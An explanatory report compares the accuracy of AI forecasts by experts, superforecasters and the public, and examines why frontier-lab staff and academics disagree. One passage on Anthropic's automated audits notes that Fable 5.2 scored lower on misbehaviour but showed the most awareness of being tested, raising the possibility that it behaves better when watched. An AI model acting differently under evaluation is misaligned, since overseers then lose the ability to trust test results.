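Most opinions in surveys, interviews and open letters concern events that are decades away or have no date, so nobody can check them yet. A few projects have instead asked people for probabilities of specific events by specific dates and compared the answers with what happened. These projects mostly cover short-term progress and rarely separate frontier-lab staff from other experts, but they provide the most direct evidence of how accurate different groups are.

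### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy for yes-or-no events. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 (0.8 squared) and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.04 and 0.49.

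The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best (lowest) score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. If they report 0.7, they can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. They can expect 0.30 if they exaggerate and report 1, and 0.25 if they are overly cautious and report 0.5.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecaster may have been lucky. A fair comparison needs many questions, preferably on unrelated subjects, because one surprise can determine the scores on several related questions.

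### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts specialised in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

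In this exercise, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Participants had months to argue with each other and revise their answers, so hasty guesses alone don't explain the gap.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

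| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

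This counts slightly in the experts' favour. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The climate questions help explain why the experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to the overall results. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields, experts expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The AI result could therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as any special insight into language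 models.

Neither experts nor superforecasters did well against simple methods. The average participant failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Taking the median answer improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

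### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent test involved people who expected AI to advance very quickly. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later reviewed 421 forecasters' answers.

The AI Digest recruited its participants mainly through its newsletter and social media, and they were far from a cross-section of machine learning researchers. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. In these respects they were more like the people at the 2026 existential-risk summit than the respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

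| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
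| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI also described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%. That result was later corrected to 72.6%, so the forecast now looks like another clear underestimate.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. During the survey period, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best known score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before that news was around 30% below the final result, and the median made afterward was around 10% above it. Combining the two sets of forecasts gave a figure closer to the result than either median.

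Forecasters were less accurate about real-world outcomes than about benchmarks. They underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also expected AI to become a much bigger public concern than it did.

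Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts create CBRN threats.

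Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. 58% of the ranges for revenue and 87% of those for SWE-bench Verified contained it, so these forecasters were overconfident about revenue but not about SWE-bench Verified.

#### Timelines and accuracy

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. On the organisers' accuracy scale, where higher is better, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

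One year of benchmark results is a weak test of timelines. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to arrive late because they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are, a disagreement that a high score on SWE-bench Verified would not settle.

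The review compares accuracy by timeline but not by occupation, so it can't show whether professional AI researchers did better than interested amateurs, or lab staff better than academics.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, compares forecasts across professions. The institute asks the same people new questions every month and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, whom the institute chose as the kind of people policymakers would likely consult.

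*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, divides the experts into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies, which the institute lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. These 20 make up only 6% of the experts. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that AI models run on, so fewer than 20 may have worked at frontier labs in the usual sense. Even if all 20 answered a question, the margin of error on a percentage would be about 22 points.

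#### Differences between professions

The institute compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the institute concluded that the professions largely expect the same future. The finding casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff enthusiastic.

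The groups are too small to rule out moderate differences, though. The panel's second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals and 60 economists. With groups of that size, the shares giving a particular answer would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Like the conference surveys, the comparison treats all industry members as one group, which could hide the views of the 20 people at leading companies.

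Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between professions. A quarter of the experts on the panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

#### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In the first three surveys, superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of forecasts. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they predicted that self-driving cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the experts predicted 20%. The public predicted 12%, and it also expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

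By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer seemed more cautious than the other groups. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Median forecast, April to June 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
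| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the average among people who answered both times rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The superforecasters started lower and ended nearly level with the experts.

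The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

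The panel's forecast is about a decade later than the conference authors' 2047 for HLMI, even though HLMI is a harder target, and decades later than the dates lab leaders gave in late 2026. More than half of the panel's experts are economists or policy specialists, but the institute's earlier comparisons suggest that replacing them with computer scientists wouldn't change the result much. It may matter more that the question made people separate whether the target would be reached from when.

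#### Votes and probabilities

The institute corrected one of the panel's first results in response to criticism. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

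The survey asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Critics in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Two panellists with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected vote is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%. The other gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, which also gives 23%.

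The question asked panellists to predict votes because nobody can measure "rapid progress" objectively, whereas the institute can count votes in 2030 and score the predictions. However, the answers don't reveal what each person expects to happen. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for an ordinary probability, and others may have done the same.

The institute corrected the launch post on 25 November 2025 and revised the paper. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but can't recover the missing probabilities. It doesn't affect the panel's forecasts of things like electricity use or benchmark scores, which didn't depend on this question.

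### Early results from the panel and the 2023 survey

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The miss looks slightly smaller in absolute terms, because the test had only 15 problems and the model solved five.

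The forecasts for software tasks looked too low almost as quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

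The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, resolved the question in November 2026. A 60% forecast scores 0.16, while the most confident quarter of experts score 0.04 or better and the least confident quarter score 0.49 or worse.

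Those scores overstate the typical expert's accuracy, because a forecast of a proof by 2040 gets the same score whether the proof comes in 2026 or 2039. Someone who gave 60% by 2040 presumably thought a proof within 15 months was much less likely.

Some milestones in the 2023 AI Impacts survey can also now be checked. Its combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents could often complete software jobs of this kind by 2026, so both milestones have probably arrived early. Early arrival doesn't by itself make a forecast of "at least 50% by 2028" wrong. It also can't show whether industry or academic researchers were more accurate, because the forecasts cover the whole sample.

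The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform superforecasters by 2028. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched them. The median forecast may still prove accurate, since it was about AI outperforming superforecasters.

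In nearly all of these early results, AI moved faster than the typical panellist expected. The institute plans to compare the accuracy of different expert groups as more questions come due, but its summaries of the surveys up to July 2026 don't include accuracy scores by group.

### Near-term accuracy and estimates of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The results therefore do not support the idea that the people who predicted benchmark scores best also had the most reliable estimates of catastrophe.

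Accuracy may still matter, since 38 questions measure skill only roughly and many had nothing to do with AI. But there is good reason to expect a weak link, because the two kinds of forecast require partly different skills. Predicting a mathematics score mostly requires a sense of how fast models are improving. Predicting extinction also requires judgements about whether very capable systems would pursue harmful goals, whether people could stop them, and how governments would respond.

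In the panel's survey on major risks, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving the moderate scenario aside, someone who accepts both numbers and thinks slow progress is four times as likely as rapid progress would arrive at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If surprising benchmark results persuaded them that rapid progress was 60% likely, their estimate would rise to 6.8%.

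A poor record on AI progress is therefore a reason to doubt a low estimate of catastrophe only if that estimate depends on slow progress, rather than on confidence in human control. Similarly, a lab researcher who correctly predicted every benchmark score in 2025 would have earned some trust about next year's models, but not about whether 10% is the right estimate of catastrophe in a world of rapid progress. The same panellists also expect large benefits in that world. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow.

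Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement over extinction either. The specialists' 3% forecast implies a 97% chance that humanity reaches that year without an AI-caused extinction, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

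The tournament's next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030 and test beliefs about AGI more directly. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

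## Why the groups disagree

Lab staff, academics and safety researchers may disagree for several reasons. Lab staff may have seen evidence that other people haven't (exposure), or they may have held their views before they applied for the job (selection). They may also gain money or standing from their opinions (incentives), or have picked them up from colleagues (culture). Similar explanations apply to academics and safety researchers. All four explanations could be true at once, but only exposure implies that one group knows something the others don't. Forecasting records are still too short to show which group is closest to the truth.

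### Exposure to unreleased models and internal data

Frontier-lab staff can use models before the public does, and they see experiments and costs that their employers keep secret. If this access causes the disagreement, people's forecasts should change after they join a lab. The gap between lab staff and outsiders should also be widest on questions that internal data can answer, and it should narrow when labs publish the data.

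Some of these data became public in late 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist had released similar figures the month before. Kaplan's post also showed how far Anthropic's private models were ahead of its public ones. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports that an internal model from November scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

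That lead of 6.9 points equals about two or three months of progress. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rose by 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 points a month, and those of its released Fable models rose by 4.7 points between June and August, or about 2.4 points a month. An academic who follows new releases closely is therefore only a few months behind on what the best models can do, and that gap alone can't explain forecasts that differ by a decade.

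Before OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture, some of its staff must have known about the proof, but after the announcement everyone could take it into account.

#### How much computing power the models needed

Secrecy about training compute could have a longer-lasting effect. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. IT之家, another Chinese site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

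An outsider who overestimates how much computing power a company used will underestimate how much better methods contributed. Suppose a company's new model performs as well as its previous one would have with ten times the computing power. An outsider who thinks the company used ten times as much will attribute the whole improvement to scaling. If the company only doubled its computing power, better methods account for the remaining factor of five. The outsider might then expect progress to slow when chips or electricity run short, while a lab researcher who knows the true figure would have less reason to expect that. The two could therefore disagree about timelines even if they agreed about everything else.

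The disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest ones may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for training.

#### What inside knowledge leaves open

People with full access can still disagree about what the data mean. METR had access to confidential information when it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders are missing something important. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations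 were very unsure how to combine it.

OpenAI's loss figures are an example of this. The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the figures showed "remarkable acceleration" over about a year. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, according to 机器之心, but found no comparable acceleration in the models' scores on the capability index.

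Even two people at the same lab may see different evidence. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical pre-training loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, so a researcher who worked on it would have seen a lot of progress that a colleague who watched only the loss would have missed.

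Using AI every day doesn't make someone a good judge of its effects. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an internal survey about how staff use AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample size and questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

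Internal data are most useful for predicting what the next few models will be able to do, how much they will cost to train, and how far AI is speeding up research. They are less useful for predicting whether people could control systems far more capable than today's, because nobody has such a system to test. Labs have some evidence about danger, but it can be hard to interpret. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, Anthropic found less misbehaviour in the larger ones, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

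Some of what people call inside knowledge is available to outsiders. Participant 10, a former frontier-lab employee whom Field and colleagues interviewed, attributed much of the gap between labs and academia to first-hand experience of how fast AI had improved. By this account, people at the labs remembered objections from two and four years earlier that had turned out to be wrong. An academic could check most of those objections against released models. If lab staff know more about how the objections held up, it may be because they pay more attention.

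### Selection into jobs

Lab staff and academics could hold very different views simply because people choose workplaces that fit what they already believe. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, suggested in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that someone who is very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to work for a company that is investing heavily in them. Lab researchers similarly told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often left academia to join frontier labs.

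A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 100 expect AGI soon. If 10% of those 100 join a frontier lab, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the lab will have 28 researchers, of whom 10 (36%) expect AGI soon. Among the 972 who stayed elsewhere, 90 (9%) do. In a survey, lab staff would be about four times as likely as the others to expect AGI soon, although they had learned nothing new.

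The table gives the share of lab staff who would expect AGI soon, which depends on how common that belief is to begin with and how strongly it affects people's choice of job.

| Researchers who expect AGI soon | Twice as likely to join | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |

Selection continues after people are hired. If one of the 10 believers and nine of the 18 others left the lab, half of the remaining staff would expect AGI soon, but only one of the 10 who left would. Someone who compared current with former employees might conclude that people become more sceptical once they leave the company, but again nobody would have changed their mind.

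High salaries would weaken the effect, because they attract people regardless of when they expect AGI. If half of the lab's recruits came for the pay and had the same mix of views as the whole field, the share who expected AGI soon would fall from 36% to 23%.

#### Safety teams

Selection is probably stronger for safety researchers. About a tenth of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, while half of the people at the 2026 existential-risk summit gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least that chance. For selection alone to explain this difference, people with such high estimates would have to be roughly nine times as likely as others to enter the field.

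A ratio of nine is easy to believe for a career that depends so heavily on one belief. The figure is only illustrative because the two surveys differ so much, but it shows that the summit attendees' estimates could be high even if they had discovered nothing that other researchers missed.

#### Academics who turned labs down

Some academics stay at universities because no lab has offered them a job, while others have refused an offer. Those who refused could be unusually sceptical that AGI will arrive soon. Suppose that labs make offers to 100 academics, 40 of whom expect AGI soon. If three quarters of those 40 accept, but only a quarter of the other 60 do, 55 decline. Only 10 of those 55 (18%) expect AGI soon, compared with 67% of those who accept. The views of the academics best qualified to work at a frontier lab would then not represent those of similarly qualified people as a whole.

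Self-selection could also keep the most worried researchers out of labs. An academic who expects AGI soon and thinks it will be disastrous has a good reason to refuse to help build it. Universities might therefore keep these researchers as well as those who doubt that labs will succeed. People at labs would then expect AGI early but fear it less than people elsewhere with the same timelines. People also turn down lab jobs because they like teaching or don't want to move to San Francisco, and those decisions have little effect on the mix of views.

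#### What selection can't explain

Selection sorts people by the views they already have, so it can't explain why the whole field changed its mind. The AI Impacts forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and most respondents can't have changed jobs in that time. Between 2025 and 2026, experts on the forecasting panel that follows the same people over time also raised their estimates of AI's impact. Some evidence or argument must have reached people wherever they worked.

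Selection does not show that lab staff are wrong, either. People who joined a lab early because they expected language models to improve quickly were right about that. Selection only means that a difference in views between two workplaces is not, by itself, evidence that either group has better information.

### Money, reputation and influence

People may say what benefits them without believing it, or they may come to believe it. An anonymous survey can reveal only the first. An employee who privately doubts the company's forecasts can admit it anonymously, but one who has talked themselves into believing them will give the same answer with or without anonymity.

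Frontier labs benefit when investors think that AGI is near. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is key to this. More sceptical participants thought this gave labs a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Many employees also own shares, whose value depends on the same expectations.

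Owning shares in their employer gives lab staff a financial reason to predict early AGI, but no obvious reason to predict extinction. If money were the main influence on their views, they should be confident that powerful AI is coming and that their employer can control it. Many do expect it soon, but the hundreds who signed *Pacing the Frontier* publicly questioned whether anyone can control it.

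Academics have interests too. A researcher seeking a grant to develop a new approach to AI has to argue that existing ones aren't enough. One whose speciality has lost ground to large language models may find it comforting to think that those models will soon reach a limit. Universities have also lost influence over the direction of the field. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. Asked in an open question about their greatest worry, one wrote that the "leading edge of research is not in universities", and another complained that only rich organisations could afford the hardware.

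Resentment probably isn't a major influence on most academics, though. Worries about the research system accounted for only 0.9% of the answers to that question, and worries about cost for 0.6%. Some academics also have reason to judge the labs generously, since they hope to get research funding, access to models or a job from them.

Safety researchers have a reason to be slower to accept good news than bad, because one who concluded that the risk was negligible would be arguing for an end to their own funding. Flood engineers and epidemiologists are in the same position, and few people take this as evidence that floods and epidemics aren't dangerous. Safety researchers employed by a frontier lab also face pressure in the opposite direction, because their employer would like to hear that its safeguards work.

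#### Are the warnings marketing?

Self-interest is one possible explanation for extinction warnings. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield in March 2025 that companies have made huge investments that have to pay off, so they tell the public that AI "is so dangerous that only I can operate it". Such a warning also advertises the product's power and implies that everyone should depend on the company that issued it.

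The usual reply is that some warnings work against the interests of the people or companies that make them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to make his. Other warnings can lead to regulation. About a week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to regulate the signatories' employers. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, citing the need for more work on safety.

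Anthropic has also asked for stricter rules. It supported a California law that sets the threshold for regulating a model at 10²⁶ training operations, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering that to 10²⁵. According to IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors and more of its models would therefore fall between the two thresholds.

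These company decisions are weaker evidence of sincerity than they first appear. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see how much computing power its competitors use, so the claim about who would be affected most is a guess. Announcing that the company needs less computing power than people thought is also good publicity. A large company may welcome regulation that costs it money if smaller competitors find the rules even harder to follow, which is close to what Kersting suspects. An employee who resigns has much less to gain, so Coxon's decision is harder to explain as marketing.

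The marketing theory also applies to only some of the people who are worried. It might explain a chief executive's speech, but not why the median AI Impacts respondents in academia and industry both gave a 5% chance of extinction. Barfield notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, have also warned about powerful AI.

Part of the dispute stems from different timelines. Kersting could understand the fear of losing control of AI, but thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did, and was far more concerned about present harms such as discrimination. A company's warning about AGI looks like advertising to someone who expects AGI to be far off, but overdue to someone who expects it in three years. The sacrifices people make for their views can show that they are sincere, but not that they are right.

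### Professional culture

Researchers also learn from their colleagues which opinions sound intelligent. Academics in the interviews said their profession rewards criticism, while lab staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion. If culture causes the disagreement, people who change jobs should gradually come to agree with their new colleagues, even if they see no confidential data and own no shares.

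Culture can change what people say more than what they think. The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022, for instance, misjudged what their colleagues believed about scaling. If everyone in a department assumes that their colleagues would laugh at a forecast of early AGI, nobody will make one in public, and the silence will seem to confirm the assumption. People in a lab where everyone assumes that their colleagues expect AGI soon could make the opposite mistake.

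The large surveys provide some evidence that where researchers work does not strongly affect their views on AI risk. Industry and academia reward different things, but researchers in both gave almost the same answers about extinction. However, most industry respondents probably worked outside the frontier labs, and the culture inside those labs may be quite different.

#### The certainty trough

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that people's confidence in a technology depends on their position, but does not simply rise with how close they are to it or how much they know about it. The theory grew out of research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), summarises. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were often unsure of it, while those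 who relied on their results were more confident. The most doubtful were outsiders who opposed the missiles, such as politicians who wanted the United States to spend more on bombers.

A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology starts fairly high, dips for the users (the "trough") and rises steeply for the opponents.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie but sum up their own results with the phrase "distance lends enchantment", meaning that a technology looks more impressive from further away. This claim is simpler than MacKenzie's because it implies that enthusiasm keeps growing with distance, while in MacKenzie's account doubt returns among the people who feel most alienated.

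Their 2023 survey doesn't fit the simpler claim well. The British public is further from AI than AI researchers are, but much less enchanted with it. In the survey, 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers, and 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. These figures could fit MacKenzie's theory if much of the public belongs with the opponents at the far end of the graph, but testing that would require a third group, such as managers who buy AI systems without building them.

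The survey also provides little direct evidence about how certain individual researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise how varied the researchers' hopes and fears are, but people can disagree without being uncertain. For example, half of a department could be sure that AI will destroy jobs while the other half is sure that it won't.

The same problem affects another survey they cite, in which Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found that 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public were "ambivalent" about AI. That study used the word for people who saw both high risks and high benefits, and a person can be quite confident about both.

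MacKenzie's theory is also hard to test on AI because it is unclear which group each person belongs to. Lab researchers produce the technology, but they also use it every day to write code. An academic might count as a producer for inventing a training method, as a user for studying someone else's model, or as an opponent for having lost funding to it. Someone testing the theory could therefore make almost any result fit by choosing how to classify people. The reading group makes a related criticism of the original graph in its post, which is that the graph puts everyone on a single line even though people's opinions of missiles depended on their politics as well as their closeness to the research.

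Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modellers also found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, and that the modellers were sometimes worse than users at noticing a model's faults. If the same happens in AI, the people who train a model may be less aware of its weaknesses than a customer who sees it fail every day.

The interviews with AI researchers don't clearly support the theory either. It predicts that the people who build AI will be very uncertain, but most of the current lab staff saw a clear path to automated research. They may have been confident about the direction and unsure about everything else. A better measure of certainty would be the width of each person's forecast, such as the number of years between their 10% and 90% dates. The AI Impacts survey already collects enough information to estimate this for each respondent, so adding a question about frontier-lab employment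 would allow a direct test.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when people change jobs, hide their names or sell their shares.

| Observation | Exposure | Selection | Incentives | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after joining a lab | Views change when people see new evidence | Views already differed before joining | Views change once pay depends on the company | Views drift towards those of colleagues |
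| After leaving | People keep what they learned, but it goes out of date | Views stay the same, but leavers may differ from stayers | Views change once people have no stake | Views drift towards those of new colleagues |
| Anonymous and named answers | Same | Same | Different, if people hide their doubts | Different, if people fear their colleagues' reactions |
| Staff with and without shares | Same | Same, unless believers prefer shares to cash | Different | Same |

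Following the same people as they join labs would be the most informative approach. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same experts, so it should capture some of these moves. If 5% of the roughly 320 experts who started outside the leading companies joined one during the study, those 16 people would be enough to reveal a large change of opinion but not a moderate one. Researchers could also compare lab employees' current forecasts with what they wrote before they were hired, although people who write about AGI in public are unlikely to be typical recruits.

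Data on former employees are very limited. Field and colleagues interviewed four, whose views were mixed. Even a much larger sample would be hard to interpret, because people often leave a lab when they start to disagree with it. It would help to know what they thought while they still worked there.

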